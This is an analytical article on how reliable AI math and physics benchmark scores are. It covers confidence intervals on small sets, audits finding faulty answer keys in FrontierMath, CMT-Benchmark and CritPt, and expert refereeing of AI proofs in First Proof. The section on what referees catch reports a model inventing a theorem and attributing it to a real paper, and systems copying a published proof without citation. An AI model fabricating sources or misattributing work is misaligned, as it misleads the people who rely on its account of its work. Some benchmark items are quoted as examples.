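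The three highest scores that Artificial Analysis lists for the original CritPt questions are 35.7%, 35.4% and 32.9%, all from Claude Fable 5.2 on different settings. These scores fit 125, 124 and 115 correct answers out of 350 (five runs of 70 challenges). If all 350 answers were independent, the top score would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. If the model instead got the same result on a given challenge in every run, the repeat runs would add no information, and the uncertainty would be about 11 points. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between, and the top two scores differ by only 0.3 points, or one answer.

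Small sets can also affect widely quoted numbers. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the hard subset of CritPt v2 makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so each of the subset's 40 challenges is worth a quarter of a point.

### Two questions on variational Monte Carlo

The uncertainty gets much worse when a small benchmark reports scores by topic. CMT-Benchmark's results table lists percentages for eight topics but not the number of questions in each, though readers can infer the numbers from the percentages. For example, every score on exact diagonalisation is a multiple of 12.5%, so that topic has eight questions. The same reasoning gives the sizes of six other topics, which leaves two questions for variational Monte Carlo, where every score is zero.

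| Topic | Questions | GPT-5 solved | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | 5 | 1 | 4–62% |
| Exact diagonalisation | 8 | 3 | 14–69% |
| Density matrix renormalisation group | 4 | 0 | 0–49% |
| Quantum Monte Carlo | 6 | 1 | 3–56% |
| Variational Monte Carlo | 2 | 0 | 0–66% |
| Projected entangled pair states | 3 | 2 | 21–94% |
| Statistical mechanics | 6 | 2 | 10–70% |
| Other | 16 | 6 | 18–61% |

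All eight intervals include 30%, GPT-5's overall score, so GPT-5 could be equally good at every topic and still produce these results. Pan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models did comparatively well on projected entangled pair states, and they list variational Monte Carlo among the persistent gaps.

All 17 models failed both questions on variational Monte Carlo, but this is stronger evidence that those two questions were hard than that the method is hard for models in general. No model solved 18 of the 50 problems, so two problems picked at random would both be among those 18 about one time in eight. With eight topics, it is not very surprising that no model solved any question in the smallest. The two questions may also have been faulty. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 30 of the 50, and at that rate two questions picked at random would both be faulty more than a third of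 the time.

Larger benchmarks have the same limitation when someone divides them into categories. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contained fewer than three problems.

### Questions by the same author

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. In reading tests with several questions about each passage, though, a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller shows that accounting for this tripled the standard error for one such test, DROP, but increased it by only about 10% for another, RACE-H.

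In an expert benchmark, questions by the same author can be grouped in much the same way. A physicist who forgets to state a convention in one question may well forget it in the next. Authors also tend to write about the subjects of their own papers, and may reuse a trick that the models have already failed on.

If each author writes $m$ questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions by the same author, then $n$ questions are worth only about

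$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. CMT-Benchmark has 19 authors, so the average is about 2.6 questions each, or more if some of them wrote none. With a correlation of 0.3, its 50 questions are worth about 34, and GPT-5's interval widens to 17–47%. It would be wider still if a few people wrote most of the questions. The 0.3 is only an assumption, because the published results don't show who wrote what. Benchmark builders could attach an anonymous author code to each question, which would let others estimate the real figure.

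Even with that information, Miller's correction may be too small for a benchmark of this size. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated benchmarks with related questions, and its intervals were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that accounted for how the questions were grouped was reliable at every size.

CritPt is probably less affected by this, because more than 50 people wrote its 71 challenges. Some of the titles still share a topic. Two are about convection in fluids, two about Nieh–Yan gravity, a modified theory of gravity, and two about LaMET matching, a technique for studying the particles inside a proton.

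CritPt's checkpoints are a clearer case, because the 187 in the test belong to only 70 challenges, and checkpoints in the same challenge share a setup. GPT-5 consistently solved 15.5% of the checkpoints (29) when it could run code and 14.4% (27) when it could also search the web. The difference is two checkpoints, which could both belong to a single challenge. Zhu and colleagues see the result as further support for their claim that the answers can't be looked up. The claim may well be right, but this comparison is almost no evidence for it.

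### Topics follow the people recruited

CritPt's contributors wrote about their own research, so its mix of topics depends on who took part. Of the 71 challenges, 25 involve condensed matter, 17 quantum information and 14 atomic and optical physics. Seven involve nuclear physics, two fluid dynamics and two biophysics. Nearly half the challenges count towards more than one area. The two in fluid dynamics are probably the pair about convection, in which case none of the challenges covers turbulence.

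Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't include every type of task, and describe their selection as a "representative cross-section". It may represent the contributors' work fairly well, but it isn't a random sample of physics topics. Miller's statistics treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary larger pool. For CritPt, the natural pool is the questions that the same physicists would have written under the same rules. A confidence interval therefore indicates how much the score might change with another set of questions from those physicists, but it doesn't show how a model would do in fields with very few contributors.

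The mix of topics can decide which model comes first. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5 beats o3 by 30% to 26% when every question counts equally, but o3 leads by 26.7% to 26.5% when every topic counts equally. GPT-5's lead comes from the 16 questions in the "other" category, where it solved six and o3 solved three. Which average is more appropriate depends on what the user wants to know.

Organisers could make coverage more even by setting a quota for each subfield before they recruit, but reliable scores for each subfield would still take a great deal of expert work. Fifty separate challenges in each of CritPt's 11 areas would make 550. At 40 hours each, they would take 22,000 hours, about eight times what the present set took, and each area's score would be no more precise than CMT-Benchmark's overall score.

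### The case for a small set

A small benchmark can still show large differences between models. GPT-5 solved 15 of the CMT problems and GPT-4o solved one. The chance of such a lopsided result between two equally good models is below 0.1%, regardless of which problems each one solved.

*Micro-benchmarks* are small selections of questions from a larger test. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) similarly found that as few as ten well-chosen questions can give a general sense of how good a model is, but can't reliably rank models of similar ability. According to the summary in AI Responsibly's *Major Theme at ICLR 2026*, very small selections couldn't consistently rank models 3.5 to 4 points apart, and doing so may take about 250 questions. The result for ten questions also depends on selecting them using earlier models' results on the larger test, and a panel writing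 50 new problems has no larger test to select from.

A few deep questions may also reveal more than many shallow ones, partly because their answers are harder to guess and partly because experts can examine each failure in detail. One CMT problem is to count the separate blocks that a small quantum system's states fall into, given its symmetries. Gemini 2.0 Flash ignored one of the stated symmetries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro each added a conservation law, although the question had ruled out extra symmetries. GPT-4o multiplied two counts together and halved the result. All four models scored zero, but their developers would have different mistakes to fix. One question can't show how common such mistakes are, though, and an expert has to read the answers to find them.

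The best argument for a small set is that specialists have time to check it. The twenty specialists in the earlier example could produce either 100 questions without review or 50 with one full review each. Suppose 15% of their drafts have a wrong reference answer and a reviewer catches 70% of these, so that about 5% of the smaller set is still faulty. A model that solves 60% of sound questions and gets no credit on faulty ones would score about 51% on the large set and 57% on the small one. Sampling error is about 5 points with 100 questions and 7 with 50. With both sources of error combined, the score would typically differ from the true 60% by about 10 points on the large set and 8 on the small one.

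The smaller set therefore gives a better estimate of how much the model can do. The larger set would still be better for ranking two similar models, because the faulty questions lower both scores by about the same amount.

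## 2026: audits of FrontierMath and the physics benchmarks

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors in FrontierMath at 2% of the problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be cautious. By June 2026, Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems. In September, physicists at Yale reported faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark's questions and in more than a third of the CritPt challenges they checked.

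### Errors in 147 of 350 problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI first disclosed on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
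|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the easier tiers (43%), but they were harder to repair. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch doesn't give reasons, but one likely explanation is that slips in standard calculations are easier to correct than gaps in research-level arguments, which can leave a problem with no known answer.

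Epoch AI has said little about how the audit worked. Its dated publication list, *AI in math*, includes no report on the audit, so the number of false flags is unknown. The only description of the faults is in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary that cites no sources. It mentions lost signs, off-by-one counts, and errors in turning correct ideas into checking code, and it credits GPT-5.5 with finding many of them. The description of the faults is at least plausible, since one of Epoch's own sample solutions has a slip in its code.

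The same commentary describes a large jump in scores, with GPT-5.5 at about 72.5% on the repaired Tier 4. It doesn't give the model's score on the old version, so these figures don't show how much of the jump came from the repairs.

The errors change what the older scores mean. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that further attempts would raise this to less than 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors, leaving about 20% of the problems that were probably too hard for the models of the time. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, errors alone could account for all 30 points. Models must have matched a few of the faulty answers, so some of the unsolved problems were probably sound and too hard for them, but there may have been very few of these.

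GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, but if a third of the stored answers were unusable, it had solved roughly three quarters of the problems with usable answers. The human teams at MIT had worked on FrontierMath problems a year before the repairs, so some of their answers that were marked wrong may also have been correct.

### What the first reviewers had counted

In 2024, Epoch estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. According to the reference website systems-analysis.ru, an early second review covered 35 problems. Two had wrong answers, which is close to 1 in 20, but six had missing assumptions and two were too easy to guess. If these were all different problems, the reviewers found faults in 10 of the 35, or 29%. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 16% to 45%, which includes the 42% that Epoch found in 2026. The 2024 estimate seems to have counted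 only wrong answers, so the early reviewers may have done a better job than it suggested.

In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, a reader pointed out that the first of Epoch's public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author agreed. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, although the problem was the first example that anyone curious about the benchmark would see.

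### How a model finds what a reviewer missed

To check a FrontierMath problem properly, a reviewer has to solve it. Epoch says this takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. At eight hours each, 350 problems would take 2,800 hours. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but a reader can easily accept the author's mistakes. A model can attempt a problem many times from the statement alone.

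Looking for faulty problems among a model's disagreements with the answer key is useful only once the model is good enough. When FrontierMath was new, the best models solved 2% of it. Suppose a third of the problems are faulty and a model never matches a faulty answer. If it solves 2% of the sound problems, 34% of its disagreements involve a faulty problem, which is hardly better than picking problems at random. If it solves half of the sound problems, the share rises to 50%, and if it solves 90%, to 83%. The same formula explains why a model filter collects faulty questions, an effect that an auditor can use to find them.

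FrontierMath's format also helps auditors find errors in the answer key. If two models independently reach the same twelve-digit number and the key has a different one, the models are very unlikely to have guessed. They may both have used the same invalid shortcut, though, so a mathematician still has to decide which answer is right.

Researchers at Stanford have developed a more formal version of this idea, which Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents to a general audience. As Stanford AI Lab explains, the method starts with a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Like Land and Bikel's method, it flags questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. It also flags pairs of questions where models that answer one correctly tend to get the other wrong.

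A language model then reads the question, the stored answer and several models' replies. It judges whether the question is valid and, if not, whether the cause is an ambiguity, a wrong answer or the grading. Human experts check its judgements. The researchers tried the statistical part on nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty.

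They tested the language-model part on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were faulty, 28 of them because of the grading. For instance, a grader might reject "$4.00" because the answer key has "4". Of the questions that OpenAI's o1 flagged, 98% were faulty. Such faults can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top afterwards.

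The statistics don't help with questions that no model gets right, such as the 18 in CMT-Benchmark's first results, because every model scores zero whether the question is hard or its answer key is wrong. A model has to read those questions to check them. According to Stanford AI Lab, a model can spot ambiguities and wrong answers effectively when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models can already solve nearly everything in it. GSM8K reached that point long before FrontierMath did.

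Models have also become much better at finding errors in general. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors models could find in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 99%. These papers are not research mathematics, and the 99% comes from a test with one error per paper. It also doesn't count false alarms, which take up human reviewers' time.

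False alarms matter most when a benchmark is already fairly clean. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, experts independently solved a random sample of machine-generated questions and a second sample containing only questions that at least one of two strong models had missed. The random sample had 3 wrong answers in 202 questions (1.5%), and the second had 2 in 88 (2.3%).

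The difference could easily be chance, and it couldn't have been very large anyway. The better of the two models missed between 28% and 50% of the questions, depending on the subject. Even if the models had missed every faulty question, faults would have been at most about two to three and a half times as common among the missed questions as in the whole set. The experts therefore spent time on 88 questions and found no fault in nearly all of them. Model disagreement is a good guide to faults in a benchmark where a third of the answers are wrong, but a poor one where only 1 or 2% are.

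### Tier 4 after the repairs

Three months later, Tier 4 was nearly solved. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on version 2. According to Epoch AI, two of the remaining 43 problems are public and the main scores use only the private ones, so this corresponds to 40 out of 41. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 out of 48. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

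OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark can't explain this result. Epoch had withheld 20 of the old version's 48 private problems from OpenAI. Epoch later removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 should remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them.

The high score is also good evidence that the repairs worked. If a mathematician corrects an answer and a later model independently reaches it, the answer is probably right. The check would be better if no model had taken part in the corrections, because a mathematician may have accepted a model's mistaken answer that a later model would repeat. That could have happened with a problem or two, but it is unlikely to have happened with most of the 40.

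Epoch has since begun to examine other organisations' benchmarks as well. In October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information about benchmark quality.

### How the Yale physicists worked

Physicists found the leading models very capable in their own work, yet the models scored low on physics benchmarks. In the Yale audit, Ansari and colleagues used two different procedures to find out why.

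The researchers first had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics) and 100 questions each from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, which draw on existing exercises and examinations. Physics PhD students then decided whether each of the model's 250 failures was a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. They saw the question, the stored answer, the model's reply and an AI-written preliminary review. Each student was supposed to review 30 questions and could skip up to 15 outside their expertise. The researchers dropped questions with benchmark errors.

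For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a single specialist reviewed each question, whether or not the model had failed it. The specialist repaired faulty questions where possible and supplied a verified answer. In the table below, "errors" therefore means failed questions for the first four benchmarks, but for these two it means all faults that a specialist found, including those that did not lower the model's score.

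| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. The 6% figure understates how often the model was at fault when it failed. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each question, and a single success kept the question out of the audit, which excluded any question that the model could solve but often got wrong. The students also had to record a benchmark error whenever the question was defective, even if the model's physics was wrong as well.

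The grader errors are the least controversial part of the audit. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics compare answers by fixed rules, and the PRISM-Physics grading program rejected a reply whose main difference from the stored solution was writing $bx/m$ instead of $\frac{b}{m}x$. The next table shows scores before and after the audit. Each score is an average over four attempts, except the original CritPt scores, which come from Artificial Analysis and are averages over five.

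| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind Gemini before the audit and level with it afterwards. Models write formulas in different styles, so a rigid grader can penalise some much more than others. By contrast, the ranking of models hardly changed when Alibaba's team repaired all of Humanity's Last Exam.

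### HLE-Physics: dropping the questions the model failed

GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics comes entirely from dropping 86 of the 202 questions. The original score of 47.3% equals 95.5 correct answers. If the model had earned nothing on the dropped questions, those 95.5 correct answers out of the remaining 116 would give 82%. The observed score was slightly lower, probably because the model had occasionally earned credit on the dropped questions.

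Dropping any 86 failed questions would have had the same effect, so the corrected score depends on whether those 86 really were faulty. Some clearly were. One concerns four distant stars. To one observer, the angle between every pair is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

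where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle the second observer sees between stars $i$ and $j$. The stored answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. Since $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative, no calculation is needed to see that this is impossible.

The correct answer takes only a few lines to derive. Changing observers multiplies each $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$ by one factor for star $i$ and another for star $j$. The product for pairs 1–4 and 2–3 therefore changes by the same factor as the product for pairs 1–2 and 3–4. The two products are equal for the first observer, so they are also equal for the second. The required ratio is $(1-\cos 90^\circ)/(1-\cos 135^\circ) = 1/(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}) = 2-\sqrt2$, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer.

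Other cases depended more on judgement. Across the four benchmarks, pairs of students disagreed on 56 of 196 questions, and a third review settled each dispute. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the disagreements were about whether the question or the model was at fault. If all 13 questions had been returned to the set and counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have scored about 71%, so the disputes that the audit recorded do not change the main conclusion.

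It is more vulnerable to mistakes that both students made. They had read the same AI-written review before choosing a label, and if the review contained a persuasive argument that the question was flawed, both may have accepted it. Ansari and colleagues could have measured this effect by withholding the review from some of the students.

The students did not check the other 104 questions because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had matched the stored ones, and this selection favours GPT-5.6 Sol over other models. The students could remove a faulty question that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, but the question stayed in if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match the stored answer, even when Claude or Gemini did not. This is the reverse of BERT's disadvantage on questions written to fool it, and it makes GPT-5.6 Sol's three-point lead over Fable 5 on the corrected set meaningless.

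### CMT-Benchmark: faulty questions that models could still answer

The specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, so its corrected scores don't have this problem. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61% to 87%, and the model solved 48 of the remaining 49 questions at least once in four attempts.

The audit found faults in 30 of the 50 questions (60 per cent), but many of the faults did little damage. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the stored answer at least once on 36 questions. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 16 of those 36 were faulty. A good solver could therefore still reach the stored answer on more than half of the faulty questions, perhaps because the fault was a missing assumption that the model supplied. A different specialist might have passed some of these questions, and with one reviewer per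 question, it's impossible to tell how strict the 30 judgements were.

The faults also do not explain most of the low scores from 2025. GPT-5 had solved 30% of the original questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% on them with the same stored answers. The grading and tool access had changed, but models had also become much better at condensed matter theory.

Some repairs may have made the questions easier. In the question about the quantum Ising magnet, the repaired statement about symmetry breaking sets the up–down field to zero. The original needed that condition but didn't state it, so the repaired question no longer tests whether a solver notices it. Ansari and colleagues say their repairs don't simplify the intended physics, but that is hard to verify when the question's author meant to test whether the model would make the right assumption.

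### A CritPt challenge before and after

The repair of CritPt challenge 44, whose energy could differ by a factor of four depending on the convention, is a clearer example. The challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes a magnet whose spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and interact differently along each of three bond directions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A 3-by-2 lattice with periodic boundaries, all couplings equal to 1 | Unchanged |
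| Energy formula | None | $H = -\sum_{x\text{ bonds}}\sigma^x_i\sigma^x_j - \sum_{y\text{ bonds}}\sigma^y_i\sigma^y_j - \sum_{z\text{ bonds}}\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j$ |
| Task | Count the ground states, count those in the flux-free sector, and give their energy to three decimals | Unchanged |

The added formula settles the convention by using Pauli matrices $\sigma$ instead of spin operators, which are half as large. The two counts are the same in either convention, but the energy is not, so under the original wording a solver who understood the model perfectly could still lose all credit. The formula doesn't give away any of the solution.

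### Where CritPt's missing points came from

The specialists found 21 of the 56 challenges faulty, repaired 19 and dropped two. On the remaining 54, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5%, compared with 32.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests of the original 70. The repairs explain little of this difference, since the model scored 82.6% under the Yale team's procedure on the 56 challenges with their original wording.

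The choice of challenges doesn't explain much of the gap either. Even if every answer that Artificial Analysis marked correct had been to one of those 56 challenges, the model would have scored only 40% on them, so at least 42 points must come from other differences between the two tests.

One difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex with tools enabled, whereas the official runs don't use an agent harness. Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt in 2025. But the Yale team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no tools, and its score still rose from 18% to 55%.

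The grading also differed, since CritPt's program requires an answer in a strict format, while the Yale team used a language model to judge answers. Ansari and colleagues think that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation and compare it to the grader errors on PHYBench. They may be right, but CritPt's server doesn't show which answers it accepted, so nobody outside the project can identify a correct answer that it rejected.

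The reference answers had also changed, and this is the weakest point in the CritPt result. The Yale specialists had to derive their own answers and could use AI tools, though they were responsible for verifying the results. If a specialist and an AI assistant overlook the same subtlety in a long derivation, the model under test may overlook it too, and the audit will count its answer as correct. A comparison with CritPt's private answers would show how often this happened. If the two sets of answers agree on nearly all the challenges whose wording the specialists did not change, then the low official scores came from grading and the lack of tools. If they often disagree, somebody will have to solve those challenges again.

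The high score has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements for an internal version called CritPt-Corrected. Its Fable 5.1 model averaged 88.4% on this version over 16 attempts per question, though Anthropic has an interest in its own model's score. The model, the questions and the judge all differed from those at Yale, so the closeness of the two scores is partly a coincidence. Still, two teams separately found dozens of faults between them, and in both cases a leading model then solved most of the challenges. The CritPt team's own revision lends further support, since seven models each solved at least 43% of it.

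The pattern also appears outside theoretical physics. SciCode-Verified (Hu, Huang and colleagues), an audit of a scientific programming benchmark, reports substantially higher scores after experts corrected the tasks.

### What the models still got wrong

After the corrections, 462 questions remained in the six benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 of them in at least three of four attempts. HLE-Physics had 19 of these, by far the most.

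Some of the failures were careless. In all four attempts at a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, the model used the wavelength that the question excluded. In other failures, the model overlooked a special case. A CMT-Benchmark question described a system in which electrons can pair up but may be unable to move between sites. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the system was a superconductor, which is false if the electrons can't move, because the pairs then can't carry a current.

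The model also applied correct results where they didn't hold. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of its fragments follows a simple path while they are all still flying. GPT-5.6 Sol used this fact to work out where the fragments land, even though they can land at different times. On another question, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a paper that had calculated a slightly different quantity.

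These questions all have known answers. Ansari and colleagues also tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of system that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of the problems and made considerably less progress than such systems had in mathematics.

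## 2026: grading by experts or by program instead of by a stored answer

Most of the apparent failures in the physics audit came from wrong reference answers, incompletely worded questions or rigid grading programs. Some newer projects grade some or all of their questions without a short stored answer. In First Proof, mathematicians read proofs written by AI systems. FrontierMath: Open Problems contains questions that nobody has answered, but a program can check whether a proposed answer is correct. COMPOSITE-STEM and K-Bench use language models to grade longer pieces of scientific work.

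### First Proof's trial round in February

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to find out whether AI systems could prove research-level statements on their own. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February with ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but hadn't put any of the proofs online. They posted encrypted solutions and released the key about a week later.

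Most of the questions are lemmas, intermediate steps in longer papers. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, whereas Epoch AI's advertisement for the original FrontierMath implied a rate of one question every one to three working days.

Anyone could take part, and there was no official grading. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions and said in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Scientific American reports that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules barred human mathematical help.

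### Thirty referees in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Seventeen mathematicians contributed ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They recorded in advance what was new about each proof and how hard it had been to find. An expert suggested by the problem's author refereed each human solution.

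The contributors also tried their problems on several models, under terms that barred the providers from keeping the data. The organisers dropped two candidate problems because the models' replies showed that the results followed easily from published work. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems in these trials.

The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and gave each system one attempt, 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were systems built by university teams that call publicly available models many times and check their work.

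Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They graded 39 anonymised proofs, with two or three referees reading each one. Referees rated a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. A gap needed only a minor revision if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would have to check the correction. An editorial board then used the reports to reach a single verdict.

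| System | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven problems were each passed by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include developers of the UCLA system, warns that this total is not any single system's score.

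Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems, and attributes the uncertainty to borderline proofs. Officially, it passed six. A server error at OpenAI left it without an answer to problem 6, which GPT-5.5 Pro, its main underlying model, solved by itself. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the system's developers, reports that on the nine problems both systems attempted, ProofCouncil passed six at about $350 per problem and GPT-5.5 Pro passed four at about $12 per problem.

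### What referees catch

Problem 5 asks for a proof or disproof that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The statement is true, but all three referees rejected GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof because it applied a theorem everywhere that holds only "almost everywhere". A benchmark with "true" as its stored answer would have given full credit. Referees can also recognise a valid argument that nobody had anticipated, such as ProofCouncil's proof, which took a route the contributors hadn't used and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

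On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed.

Referees can still make mistakes. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs. First Proof reduced this problem by limiting AI proofs to 12 pages, but the limit also excludes many important results.

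### The load on graders and the risk of disagreement

Thirty people working two eight-hour days provide 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 proofs. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers paid the graders.

Once specialists have checked an item with a stored answer, a program can grade any number of models on it, but specialists have to grade each new system's proofs themselves. At 12 hours per proof, grading ten proofs from another system would take about 120 hours. Grading 350 proofs, the number of answers CritPt's testers collect from each model, would take 4,200 hours. First Proof can therefore grade only one attempt per problem, so it doesn't measure how much a system's results vary between runs.

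Ten problems also leave a lot of sampling error. Six passes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%.

Disagreement among referees seems to have been a smaller problem. The referees of ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 debated whether a major gap called for rejection or major revisions, either of which would have been a fail. The proof relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature but that they thought was probably true, and they spent a lot of time trying to prove it themselves. None of the disagreements the editors describe was about whether a proof should pass.

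The referees weren't fully independent, though. They had been suggested by the people who contributed the problems, and they could ask one another mathematical questions. On problem 2, one referee called it "pretty shocking" that an AI proof cited other papers but not "mine". The referee was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Three AI systems had closely followed his published proof of a related theorem, two of them without citing it. All three still passed, because the rules gave the greatest weight to correctness.

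Other projects handle disagreements between experts differently. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, assigned two experts to each problem whenever possible and brought in a third when they disagreed. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts judge solutions to First Proof's February problems and recorded the result as "inconclusive" unless they were unanimous. This avoids forcing a decision, but it can leave a small test with very few usable results.

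### A third round in October

First Proof (2026) held another round in October, with ten new problems and thirty reviewers. Reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof could still get a low attribution score for copying. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A blank answer scored zero, so withholding a bad proof could earn a higher score than submitting it.

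ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. First Proof says each has improved by two since June, so it now seems to credit ProofCouncil with the missing problem. Siege, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted five proofs and got three right. Humanize, based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none right.

More elaborate software doesn't always help. MerLean solved only four problems, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among MerLean's base models. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten has an interval of 60% to 98%, which overlaps with its interval from June. The problems were also different from June's, so the scores alone can't show how much the system improved.

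### Checking a proof or an object by program

A proof assistant such as Lean can do part of the referees' work. The proof has to be written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. Users can also list the axioms the proof depends on. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes how software recently certified a proof of what many regard as the central problem of number theory before a complete human-readable proof existed. People still had to agree on the formal statement beforehand and check afterwards that this was exactly what had been proved.

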